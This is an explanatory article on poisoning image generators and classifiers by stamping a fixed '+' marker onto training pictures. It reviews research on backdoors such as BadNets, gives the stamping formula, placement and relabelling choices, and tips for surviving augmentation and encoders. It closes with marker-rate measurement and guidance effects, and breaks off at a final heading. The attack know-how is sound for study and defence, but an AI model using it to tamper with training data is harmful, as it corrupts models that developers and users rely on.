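# Data poisoning of image generators with a fixed visual marker

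## What does it mean to poison an image generator?

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. To poison it is to tamper with that collection beforehand, so that the finished generator behaves in a way the attacker chose. One of the simplest versions uses a fixed visual mark. The attacker stamps the same small sign, say a "+" in the lower right corner, on some of the training pictures and leaves the others alone. A generator trained on the mixture may then draw the "+" in pictures of its own. (The plus is only an illustration, and the experiments described below used other patches.)

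Attackers can poison image generators because of how developers gather training data. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, point out that strong generators usually learn from large datasets collected from many open sources, which may already contain doctored pictures. They add that developers publish finished models on open platforms such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can also spread a manipulated model.

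### How a generator learns from pictures

Image generators fall into several families, which *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) traces in rough historical order. This section starts with diffusion models because the paper describes them as the foundation of many modern text-to-image systems.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made practical, each round of training takes one picture $x_0$ from the collection, picks a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the picture with random noise $\epsilon$:

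$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the factor in front of the picture is about 0.006 by step 1,000, which leaves almost pure noise. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise. The training program computes the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. It repeats this across the whole collection and at every noise level.

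Predicting the noise well requires a good estimate of the picture underneath, so the weights come to hold information about the collection during training. The error formula treats a dog and a plus stamped over the dog's paw the same way, as pixels of $x_0$.

To generate a new picture, the program works in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each of 1,000 steps, it uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts a scaled portion of that estimate and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. The program uses no training pictures at this stage, so if a plus appears, it comes from the network's weights.

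A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to generate pictures through competition between two networks. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) train a generator to turn random numbers into pictures and a discriminator to estimate whether a picture came from the training data. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the generator ends up reproducing the distribution of the training data exactly. If poisoning puts a plus on one training picture in twenty, a perfect generator will therefore put a plus on one picture in twenty. Real networks are imperfect and can produce the plus more or less often than this baseline.

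Flow matching is a newer method related to diffusion. In *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) train a network to predict a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move to become a real one. In the version with straight paths, the correct answer is essentially the training picture minus the noise. Diffusion's paths are a special case. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists image and video generation among the method's large-scale uses. A stamped picture enters this calculation just as it enters the diffusion one, but only an experiment can show whether an effect measured on a diffusion model would be the same size in a flow matching model.

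Many diffusion models work on compressed versions of pictures instead of pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes one such design, called latent diffusion. An encoder compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model learns to generate such grids, and a decoder turns the generated grids back into pictures. Rombach and colleagues tried compression factors from 1 to 32 along each side. At a factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide, and a plus 16 pixels across shrinks to about two cells. The encoder is meant to discard only detail that people cannot see, so a clearly visible plus should survive the compression, but a very faint one might not. Developers can train the encoder once and reuse it for many generators. If they do, the doctored pictures pass through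 an encoder that was not trained on them.

To let users ask for something in particular, developers add a condition: the network receives a class label or a caption as an extra input, in training and again at generation. Rombach and colleagues feed in captions through cross-attention, a mechanism that connects parts of the image to parts of the text. The condition can also be turned up. In the method of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the training program blanks out the label $c$ at random for some of the examples, so one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At generation the two predictions combine as

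$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

With $w=0$ this is the ordinary conditional prediction. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the label makes. According to *Generative Models* (2026), the pictures then match the request more closely but vary less. Conditioning lets an attacker tie the plus to something specific, such as every picture captioned "dog".

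Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a new and usually much smaller collection, for example to teach it a style or a product. An attacker needs fewer stamped pictures to make up a large share of a small collection. Fifty would be a tenth of a fine-tuning set of 500, but a negligible share of a hundred million pictures.

### Where the stamped patch comes from

The idea of steering a neural network with a small patch became established in work on image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, began with handwritten digits. They copied a random portion of the training images, put a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels, and added them to the training set. In one variant, they gave every marked digit the label of the next digit up, such as 4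 for a marked 3.

The resulting network misread 0.48% of clean digits, slightly fewer than the 0.50% misread by a network trained without poisoned data, and gave more than 99% of stamped digits the label that the attacker wanted. The attack still worked when stamped copies made up only 10% of the training data. The corner of these images is otherwise always dark, so the patch was a very clear cue, and Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that seemed to detect only the patch.

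They then poisoned a network trained on photographs of American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the patch. The network classified 90.3% of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a Post-it on it. Some of the effect survived fine-tuning on clean Swedish signs, after which the network classified 74.9% of unstamped signs correctly but only 61.6% of stamped ones. The patch lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points in a Swedish network trained without poisoning.

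These numbers come from experiments with a strong attacker. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who hires an outside firm to train the model, so the attacker controls the whole process. In some of the digit experiments, the researchers adjusted the training settings to make the attack work. A data-only attacker can't do that, because they can change the training data but not the training code, the loss (the error formula) or the finished model.

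BadNets is both data poisoning and a backdoor, which is probably one reason people use the two terms loosely. Data poisoning is the method of adding or altering training examples to change the trained model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted during training, and in the strict sense it appears only when the model's input contains a trigger. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict sense, describing a backdoored model as one that performs normally on clean inputs and produces malicious content when the input contains the trigger.

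Poisoning and backdoors can each occur without the other. Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to set the network's weights by hand, which would create a backdoor without any poisoned data. A generator that puts a plus sign on a tenth of its pictures, regardless of the user or prompt, is poisoned but has no backdoor in the strict sense, because no secret input triggers the plus sign.

### What changes when the model draws pictures

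In a poisoned classifier, the patch is part of the input. For example, someone has to put a sticker on a stop sign to make the classifier return the wrong label. The classifier can't produce the sticker itself because it only outputs labels.

An image generator outputs pictures, so the patch can appear in its output. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied the BadNets method to diffusion models. They stamped the patch on training pictures and gave those pictures a false label or caption, but didn't change the training loss or the sampling procedure. The poisoned models then drew the patch into new images without being shown it first. An ordinary prompt such as "A photo of a garbage truck" was enough, as long as it named the class the attacker had tied to the stamped pictures.

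The owner of a generator that draws a plus can see the mark by looking at enough output. A BadNets backdoor is harder to notice, because the classifier's owner could run it for years without encountering a stamped sign, and a test on clean images would not reveal the backdoor. However, the generator's attacker no longer needs access to the model once training is over.

The terminology is inconsistent, and the same patch is called a trigger in one article and a target in another. Gu and colleagues called their patch a "backdoor trigger", which fits because the patch in the input sets off the wrong label. Pan and colleagues reused the method and the term, so in their article "trigger" means both the patch in the training pictures and the patch in the generated ones, where it sets off nothing. They also use the word for the altered starting noise and the special prompt words that activate a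 planted behaviour in earlier attacks on diffusion models. Lin and colleagues classify the attack of Pan and colleagues under "ImagePatch", a type of backdoor *target*, meaning something the attacker wants the model to produce.

A marker is the fixed visual pattern that the attacker wants to appear in generated images, and a marked image is a training image to which the attacker has added it. A trigger is a pattern in the model's input, whether a word, a picture or altered starting noise, that switches on a hidden behaviour. The same "+" can be a trigger when it is stuck on a road sign to fool a classifier and a marker when it appears in the corner of a generated landscape.

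### Two common scores and their blind spots

Researchers usually check whether the poisoned generator still makes good pictures and how often the attack works. The usual score for picture quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained classifier converts each generated picture and each reference picture into a list of numbers, and FID measures how much the two collections differ in their averages and spread. A lower FID indicates better picture quality.

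Because FID describes a whole collection with one number, a small mark may hardly change it. Pan and colleagues marked 10% of the training set and compared the resulting models with normal ones. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, the normal model scored 22.91 and the models poisoned with two different patches scored 22.88 and 22.94. On another set of photographs, both poisoned models scored slightly better than the normal one. Pan and colleagues present these figures as a check on prompts *other* than the attacked one, so the figures are good evidence that the rest of the output stays intact, but weaker evidence that FID would hardly change if most of the scored pictures contained the marker.

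FID also depends on the choice of reference images. Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 for one model when they compare its output with the training images, which they describe as standard practice, and 5.24 when they compare it with held-out test images. If the training images are the reference and some are marked, a generator that faithfully reproduces the plus could score better than one that leaves it out.

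Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended result. It does not show how often the same result would occur without an attack. In another traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, any wrong label counted as a success, and the poisoned network mislabeled 98.7% of signs with the yellow square. However, an unpoisoned network also mislabeled 18% of those signs, compared with 10% of clean signs, partly because a sticker makes a sign harder to recognize.

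Measuring an attack on a generator also requires deciding what each picture shows. Pan and colleagues used a separately trained classifier, while Lin and colleagues use either GPT-4o or another image classifier. If the judge misses small marks, the measured success rate will be too low. For a marker attack, the natural success rate is the marker rate, the share of generated images that show the marker. If the marker is a "+", the baseline rate is unlikely to be zero, because an unpoisoned generator will draw crosses on first-aid kits and Swiss flags. A marker rate of 3% could therefore reflect a working attack or no effect, depending on how often a generator trained the same way on unmarked pictures produces a "+".

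## How is a "+" marker put into a training set?

An attacker picks some training images, draws the same plus on each, chooses a label or caption for each one, and puts them back in the training set. The drawing takes a few lines of code. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to check classifiers for poisoning, assumes a patch with the same size, pixel values and position on every attacked image. The same assumption applies to the plus here.

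### Stamping the picture

The attacker first makes a mask $m$, a grid as large as the picture, with a 1 wherever the plus goes and a 0 everywhere else. If $x$ is the original picture and $c$ is the colour of the plus, the marked picture is

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot c$$

The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so the colour replaces the original pixel where $m$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged where $m$ is 0. *BadCM* (2024), which attacks models that learn from images and text together, uses the same formula with a small image patch in place of the single colour.

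The plus can also be partly see-through. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) control this with a number $\alpha$, so that a pixel of value $x$ under a mark of value $c$ becomes $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha c$. They call $\alpha$ transparency, although a value of 1 gives a solid mark. If the plus is white (brightness 255) and $\alpha$ is 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 becomes 131, which a careful viewer might notice. A pixel of brightness 250 becomes 251, which nobody would notice, and even a solid white plus is almost invisible against snow.

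The marker's colour therefore has to suit the images. Pan and colleagues used two patches, a black-and-white square that contrasts with almost any background and a Hello Kitty picture added to the photograph at a fifth of its strength. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) describes putting a block of random colours on skin images but a plain white square on chest X-rays, because the X-rays are grey. The blocks sat in the bottom right corner and were 16 to 64 pixels across, or 0.39% to 6.25% of the picture's area. That experiment is close to the plus example, since the models were GANs and every picture from one of four simulated hospitals carried the block.

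*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) counts position among the most relevant settings of a classifier backdoor, along with size, colour and poison rate. Researchers disagree about whether the position should stay fixed. *Odyssey* (2020), which describes a collection of more than 3,400 clean and backdoored classifiers, favours random positions, because a network trained with the patch always in one place may memorise the place instead of the pattern. Truong and colleagues tried both with a black square. On photographs of flowers, the fixed and random squares were the two most effective of their four patterns. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, only the fixed square remained in the top two.

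Memorising the patch's position is a weakness in a classifier, because the patch may appear elsewhere on a real object. It is not a problem when the goal is to make a generator draw a plus in the lower right corner, since the generator can learn the position along with the shape.

### A plus on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, 5,000 in each of ten classes. A plus five pixels wide and five pixels tall, with strokes one pixel thick, covers nine pixels because the strokes share the middle one. This is about 0.9% of the image. Counting from 1 at the top left, the attacker might centre the plus on column 29 and row 29. The horizontal stroke then runs from column 27 to column 31 and the vertical stroke from row 27 to row 31, leaving a margin of one pixel on the right and at the bottom.

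An attacker who poisons 5% of the whole training set marks 2,500 images. This changes 22,500 of the set's 51.2 million pixels, or fewer than one in two thousand.

### Choosing the label or caption

The simplest choice is to leave the label alone, so that a marked dog is still a "dog". Researchers call this a clean-label attack, a term that *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) uses for attacks that embed a pattern without modifying labels. The attacker wants a generator that still draws what the user asked for, but with a plus on it. A reviewer who compares pictures with labels will find no mismatch, though the plus itself remains visible. (To hide that as well, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, work logos into the pictures.)

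An attacker can also change the label of the marked pictures to a target class. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Pan and colleagues stamped pictures from the nine classes other than deer, labelled them "deer", and left the real deer pictures unmarked. The attacker hopes that requests for deer will then produce pictures that carry the mark or show the wrong thing.

The same 2,500 marked images can make up very different shares of a class:

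| What the attacker does | Marked images in the affected class | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the labels and spreads the marks over all ten classes | 250 of 5,000 in each class | 5% |
| Keeps the labels and marks only dogs | 2,500 of 5,000 "dogs" | 50% |
| Relabels marked images from other classes as deer | 2,500 of 7,500 "deer" | 33% |
| Replaces genuine deer with relabelled, marked copies | 2,500 of 5,000 "deer" | 50% |

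The share in the last column, not the 5% for the whole collection, is the right baseline for judging whether a generator produces the marker too often.

The last row follows the method of Truong and colleagues. They replace pictures in the target class with marked copies and leave the unmarked originals in their old classes, so no class changes in size. They define "poison-rate" as the share of the *target class* that they replace. In their flower collection, a rate of 10% was only about 2% of all the pictures.

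Pan and colleagues define the rate in two slightly different ways in the same article. The main text describes it as a share of the entire training set, but the appendix takes the percentage from images outside the target class. For a rate $p$ in this second sense, with $N_{nt}$ images outside the target class and $N_t$ inside it, they give the marked share of the enlarged target class as

$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt}+N_t}$$

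On CIFAR-10, a rate of 5% means 2,500 marked images by the first definition and 2,250 by the second, which is 33% or 31% of the images labeled "deer". The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the target class made up a large part of the training set.

If the training set has captions, the attacker can also add an unusual word to the caption of every marked picture. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), an extra token in front of an ordinary caption, such as one about a dog running across a field, made the model draw a patch at a preset position and leave the rest of the scene as requested. The mark is meant to appear only when someone types the word, which makes this a backdoor in the strict sense. The training set also needs unmarked pictures whose captions lack the word, so that the model learns to leave the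 plus out when the word is absent. CIFAR-10 has only class labels, so an attacker would first have to write captions for it. As Pan and colleagues point out, the published method also changes the training objective, which an attacker who controls only the data can't do.

### An experiment that used a real plus

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) trained image classifiers, not generators, on pictures marked with a plus in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*. They studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. Corrupt participants added a five-by-five-pixel plus at the top left of the object in half of their pictures from one class and gave those pictures another class's label. They labelled marked sandals as sneakers, handwritten 1s as 7s, and dogs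 in CIFAR-10 as horses.

Four of the 40 participants in the CIFAR-10 experiment were attackers. If each participant held an equal share of the dogs, the attackers marked about 250 pictures, or 0.5% of the training set. The model classified 88.6% of marked test dogs as horses, and its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 79.4%, compared with 79.0% without the attack. In a variant, each attacker stamped only one of the four lines that make up the plus, and the researchers tested the model on the complete plus.

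This is good evidence that a network can learn to detect a tiny plus from a small number of pictures. It is weaker evidence about generators, which have to draw the plus rather than only detect it as a classifier does. The server also averages the participants' changes instead of training one model on a pooled collection, so the 0.5% figure does not apply directly to training on pooled data.

*UMD* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoored classifiers, used a mark similar to a plus, a large "X" across the whole picture. On CIFAR-10 it changed the pixels by only 5 brightness levels out of 255, and the researchers had to make it ten times stronger to show it clearly in an illustration. A mark that faint would be a poor choice for someone who wants people to see it in generated pictures.

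### What happens to the mark during training

The network rarely receives the exact file that the attacker stamped. Developers usually resize, crop or flip pictures first, and an attacker who can only alter the data cannot control these steps.

Many training programs flip a random half of the pictures horizontally, swapping left and right, on each pass through the collection. The plus keeps its shape because it is symmetrical, whereas the letters in a logo would be reversed. On CIFAR-10, however, a flip moves the plus from columns 27–31 to columns 2–6, in the lower left corner. The plus therefore appears about equally often in both lower corners during training, and the generator may learn to draw it in either. An attacker who cares about the position could put the plus at the bottom centre, where a flip would shift it by at most one pixel.

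Cropping can do more damage. A common recipe for training classifiers on CIFAR-10 adds four blank pixels to every side of the picture and then cuts out a random square of 32 by 32 pixels. The plus in the lower right corner stays whole in 36 of the 81 possible squares, loses some of its pixels in 44, and disappears in one. A developer of a generator has reason to avoid this recipe, since the generator would learn to draw the blank border too. Cropping a rectangular photograph to a square is more likely, and it can be worse for the attacker. If the developer keeps the central square of a photograph 768 pixels wide and 512 pixels tall, the crop removes 128 pixels from the left and right sides, which always removes a small plus in the corner.

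Latent diffusion models use an encoder to compress each image into a smaller grid of cells. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a plus five pixels wide with one-pixel strokes is about 0.6 of a cell wide, and its strokes are an eighth of a cell thick. A plus 80 pixels wide with 16-pixel strokes is ten cells wide, and its strokes are two cells thick. If the developer first scales a photograph from 2,048 pixels wide down to 512, an 80-pixel plus on it shrinks to 20 pixels, or two and a half cells.

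A mark smaller than one cell may survive encoding, because each cell holds several numbers and the encoder computes them from a whole neighbourhood of pixels. The attacker can check without training anything, by passing a marked picture through the encoder and then the decoder. If the plus comes back as a smudge, the diffusion model won't have a clean plus to learn from. This test requires access to the same encoder, which is realistic for public models. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, they left its encoder and decoder unchanged and trained only the denoising network. They describe their square as one-tenth of the image size. If they mean the width, it spans about 51 pixels on a 512-pixel picture, or about six cells, so encoding is unlikely to erase it. An attacker can also avoid the problem by putting the pattern directly into the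 compressed grid, as in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026).

### Measuring the marker rate

Searching thousands of generated pictures for small plus signs by hand is tedious, so researchers train a detector, a classifier that sorts pictures into marked and unmarked. The easiest way to get training data for it is to stamp the marker on a random half of a clean collection. The half should be random within every class, because if only dogs were stamped, the detector might learn to recognize dogs instead of the marker.

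Pan and colleagues stamped half of the images outside the target class, then trained a detector to recognize marked images. It was 99.5% accurate on one collection and 98.2% accurate on the other. They write that they also relabelled the stamped images as the target class, but their description does not make clear how the detector distinguishes a marked image from an unmarked one that really belongs to that class, such as a picture of a garbage truck.

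High accuracy can still produce a misleading count when the mark is rare. Let $s$ be the share of marked pictures that the detector catches and $f$ the share of unmarked pictures that it flags by mistake. If the true marker rate is $r$, the detector will flag a share

$$q = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Suppose the detector is right 98.2% of the time on both kinds of picture, and a generator puts a plus on 10 pictures in 1,000. The detector finds about 10 marked pictures and wrongly flags about 18 others. The measured rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%. A researcher who knows $s$ and $f$ can correct for this by solving the equation for $r$:

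$$r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The correction requires the false-alarm rate $f$, which can't be worked out from a single accuracy figure. With 98.2% accuracy on a test set that is half marked, $f$ could be anywhere from zero, if every error is a missed marker, to nearly 3.7%, if every error is a false alarm. Pan and colleagues don't give the two error rates separately. This uncertainty matters little for a model that marks most of its pictures, but a great deal for one that marks 1% or 2%.

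Both rates may also change when the detector is run on generated pictures instead of photographs. A generated plus can be blurred, lopsided or in the wrong corner, and a detector trained only on perfect stamps may miss it. If flipped training images have led the generator to put the plus in either lower corner, a detector that checks only the right one will miss about half of the marks. A researcher can re-estimate $s$ and $f$ by checking a few hundred generated pictures by eye.

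Even an unpoisoned generator draws some crosses, so the researcher also needs a control model with the same design and training settings, trained on the same pictures without the stamps. The researcher should give both models the same prompts and run the same detector on their images.

Without a control, two attacks tested by Ozdayi and colleagues would seem equally strong, though their experiments measured wrong labels and not drawn marks. After the attacks, their models classified 100% of marked sandals as sneakers and 99.3% of marked 1s as 7s. Models trained without any attack made the same errors on 1% of the marked sandals but 21.1% of the marked 1s, possibly because a plus at the top left of a 1 makes it look a bit like a 7.

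The number of generated pictures also limits how precisely the rate of plus markers can be measured. Pan and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each model they fine-tuned and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. If a perfect detector finds the plus in 5% of 1,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.6% to 6.4%. With 10,000 pictures, it narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%. These intervals account only for random variation in the pictures a model generates. Two models trained on the same marked collection can also differ, and measuring that variation requires training several poisoned models and several clean ones.

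## Why does the trained generator reproduce the marker?

Training pushes a generator to produce the same kinds of pictures as its training set, in the same proportions. Some of the training pictures contain the marker, so it can appear in the output even when training works as intended.

Let $p$ be the distribution of clean pictures (how likely each possible picture is), $p_+$ the distribution of pictures after stamping, and $\rho$ the share of training pictures that carry the marker. The poisoned collection then follows the mixture

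$$q = (1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,p_+$$

If a generator's output follows $q$ exactly, its marker rate is $\rho$ plus a small contribution from crosses already in the clean pictures. For example, if the attacker stamps 5% of the pictures and 1% of the others already show a cross, the marker rate is just under 6%. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) reason the same way about social bias in *How I Met Your Bias*. They expect a bias in the data to reappear in the output because training fits the model to the data.

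In a generator that uses labels, the mixture of marked and unmarked images applies within each label, so the right baseline is the marked share of the affected class, whether or not the labels are correct.

### What the best denoiser predicts

A diffusion model learns to remove noise and never handles $q$ directly, so the marker has to enter through the noise predictions. The training loss is an average over pictures, so it splits into $(1-\rho)$ times the average loss on clean pictures plus $\rho$ times the average loss on marked ones, and a single network has to keep both parts low. *GoodDiffusion* (2026) writes the loss for a trigger backdoor in the same form.

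Squared error is lowest when the network predicts the average of the possible answers, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose a noisy image could have come from several training pictures, and a certain pixel was white (1) in 20% of those cases and black (0) in the rest. The best guess for the pixel is 0.2, although no training picture has that value there.

The same rule applies to marked and clean pictures. Let $D_{\text{clean}}$ be the best estimate of the original picture for someone who knows that it was clean, and $D_{\text{marked}}$ the best estimate for someone who knows that it was marked. The best denoiser for the poisoned collection is

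$$D(x_t) = (1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{clean}}(x_t) + \lambda\,D_{\text{marked}}(x_t)$$

where $\lambda$ is the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ came from a marked picture. By Bayes' rule,

$$\lambda = \frac{\rho\,p_{+,t}(x_t)}{(1-\rho)\,p_t(x_t)+\rho\,p_{+,t}(x_t)}$$

with the subscript $t$ indicating the distributions after $t$ steps of noise. Most diffusion models predict the noise instead of the picture, but either can be calculated from the other, so the best noise prediction is an average with the same weights.

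### A toy case with nine pixels

Take only the nine pixels of the small plus from the CIFAR-10 example, and suppose that each one has the value 1 in a marked picture and 0 in an unmarked one. Real photographs vary at these pixels, which makes a plus harder to recognise than it is here. Noise scales the values by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ and adds random variation with variance $1-\bar\alpha$. Comparing the two possibilities pixel by pixel and multiplying the results gives the odds that the picture was marked:

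$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\sum x - 9\bar\alpha/2}{1-\bar\alpha}\right]$$

The first factor is the prior odds, and the exponential is the evidence from the nine noisy pixels, whose sum is $\sum x$. Because each clean pixel is either 0 or 1, the best estimate of each one is $\lambda$, so when $\lambda$ is 5%, the estimate is a plus at 5% brightness.

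With 5% of the training pictures marked, the weights are as follows when the noise happens to cancel out over the nine pixels:

| $\bar\alpha$ (higher means less noise) | $\lambda$ for a marked picture | $\lambda$ for an unmarked picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Under heavy noise, the pixels provide almost no evidence of whether the marker is present, so $\lambda$ stays near 5%. As the noise falls, $\lambda$ moves towards 0% or 100%. The typical evidence grows with the number of marker pixels and with the square of the contrast, so a plus with four times as many pixels, or twice the contrast, becomes recognisable under heavier noise.

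Generation starts from pure noise, where $\lambda$ is about 5% for every picture, so the first estimate contains a very faint plus. Each step then moves the picture slightly toward the current estimate and usually adds fresh noise. If the nine pixels happen to become brighter, $\lambda$ rises and the next estimate contains a brighter plus, which brightens the pixels further. If they become darker, $\lambda$ falls and the plus fades. The finished picture therefore has either a complete plus or none.

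The share of pictures that end up with a plus is also 5%. At every noise level, the average of $\lambda$ over all noisy pictures equals $\rho$, because $\lambda$ is the probability that a picture is marked and a share $\rho$ of them are. An ideal sampler (the procedure that turns noise into a picture) matches the distribution of noisy training pictures at every level, so the average stays at 5% to the end. By then every $\lambda$ is 0 or 1, so the average is the share of pictures with a plus.

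Some samplers add no noise after the start, so the starting noise alone determines the result. In the toy case, such a sampler draws a plus whenever the nine starting values add up to more than about 4.9. Random noise exceeds that total one time in twenty without the attacker altering it.

### Why real generators depart from the baseline

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this baseline in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. They coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and trained a diffusion model to generate digits by label. Without guidance, the shares of red in the output differed from the training shares by about 2 percentage points. Colour stands in for the marker here, but a colour that covers a whole digit and appears on at least a fifth of each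 class is easier to learn than a small plus on 1% of photographs.

A real network has a limited number of weights and only approximates the best denoiser. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the plus changes fewer than one pixel in two thousand across the collection, so a network that fails to learn it has only a slightly higher training loss. Such a network, or one whose training stops early, might draw the plus too rarely or too faintly. Still, the plus should be easy to learn because it is identical every time, unlike a dog's ear. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 50 passes through the data and observed that further training did not strengthen the poisoning effect, so too little training was probably not what limited the marker's reproduction in their experiments.

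Duplicates can raise the marker rate in two ways. First, they can increase the marked share of the collection. If 5% of the distinct pictures carry a plus, and each of those appears three times while every other picture appears once, the marked share is 13.6%. Second, they can lead the generator to memorise particular training pictures and reproduce them almost exactly, including any plus on them. Memorisation raises the marker rate only if the generator copies marked pictures more often than unmarked ones, since a generator that copied every training picture equally often would still have a marker rate of $\rho$.

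Pan and colleagues tested this by comparing the effect of stamping pictures that had near-copies elsewhere in the training set with that of stamping random pictures. Stamping the near-copied pictures made the generated images resemble particular training pictures more closely. With 5% of the training set marked, it also raised the marker rate from 50.2% to 56.1% on ImageNette and from 90.4% to 94.3% on Caltech15, a set of photographs in 15 classes. With 10% marked, the rate rose from 94.0% to 99.0% on Caltech15 but only from 73.4% to 74.2% on ImageNette, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of 1,000 pictures. Marking duplicates seems to help the attacker somewhat, but the marker rate was already high with random pictures.

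The user's prompt may also match a different part of the training set than expected. Seshadri and colleagues, as described by Roos and colleagues, compared the gender balance in Stable Diffusion's output with that in its training data. Much of the apparent amplification of gender imbalance disappeared once they accounted for the difference between the detailed training captions and the short, gender-neutral test prompts. Similarly, if an attacker stamps mostly pictures with short captions, a user who types "a dog" could get the plus more often than it appears among all the dog pictures in the training set.

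The choice of sampler matters too. Roos and colleagues found that changing the sampler's settings could strengthen or weaken a bias in the output without changing the trained model. Pan and colleagues reported that switching to a different random sampler on CIFAR-10 led to a 17.1% drop in generated images with both the marker and the wrong object. They suggest that the extra randomness interferes with copying the pattern.

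*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) found that the shares of images with various visual attributes can shift between the training data and the output, even in a generator that uses neither labels nor guidance. The size of the shift was related to whether the attribute varied along a spectrum, and shifts occurred more easily when many images lay near the classifier's decision boundary. A clean plus is either present or absent, so its share should be less prone to shifting than that of an attribute such as age, though a blurred plus would be a borderline case.

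### How guidance can amplify a marker

Classifier-free guidance can change the marker rate even if the network has learned the mixture perfectly. It exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without a label. The guidance scale here is $\gamma = 1+w$, where $w$ is the weight in the earlier formula, so a scale of 1 means no guidance.

According to *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026), guidance replaces the distribution for a label $c$ with a tilted version:

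$$\tilde p(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)\left(\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma-1}$$

The tilt favours pictures that are more common under the label than in the collection as a whole. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, 30% of the dogs carry a plus, and no other pictures do. The plus then appears on 3% of the whole collection. Considering only whether a picture has a plus, the two possibilities get these weights at a scale of 2:

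$$\text{plus: } \frac{0.30^2}{0.03} = 3.00 \qquad\qquad \text{no plus: } \frac{0.70^2}{0.97} \approx 0.505$$

The tilted marker rate for dogs is $3.00/3.505$, or about 86%. It would be 61% at a scale of 1.5 and 99% at a scale of 3. If all ten classes are 30% marked, the weights become 0.30 and 0.70, and the rate stays at 30% whatever the scale. An attacker who spreads the marker evenly across classes therefore gains nothing from this effect.

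The tilt can also make a marker rarer. If 30% of dog images and 1% of images in every other class have a plus, the overall share is 3.9%. At a scale of 2, the rate in each other class falls from 1% to about 0.25%.

The 86% figure assumes that the class is judged from the marker alone. In that case, a plus proves that the picture is a dog, while a picture without a plus has a 7% chance of being one. If the rest of the picture clearly shows a dog, the plus adds no information about the class. By a result that Kim and colleagues derive for groups of people, the tilt at a scale of 2 multiplies the odds of a marker by the ratio of the average probability of the class in marked pictures to that in unmarked ones. If that probability is 100% for marked dogs and 90% for unmarked dogs, the marker rate rises only from 30% to 32%. If the two probabilities are equal, the rate stays at 30%.

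*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a two-class example. When the classes are far apart, the tilted distribution is almost the same as the ordinary one for the label. However, heavy noise makes the classes overlap, so guidance can still have an effect early in generation. Whether it favours a plus at that stage should depend on whether the plus is still recognisable through the noise. Guidance might therefore favour a large marker more than a small one, but this is a conjecture.

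### Do real guided generators follow the formula?

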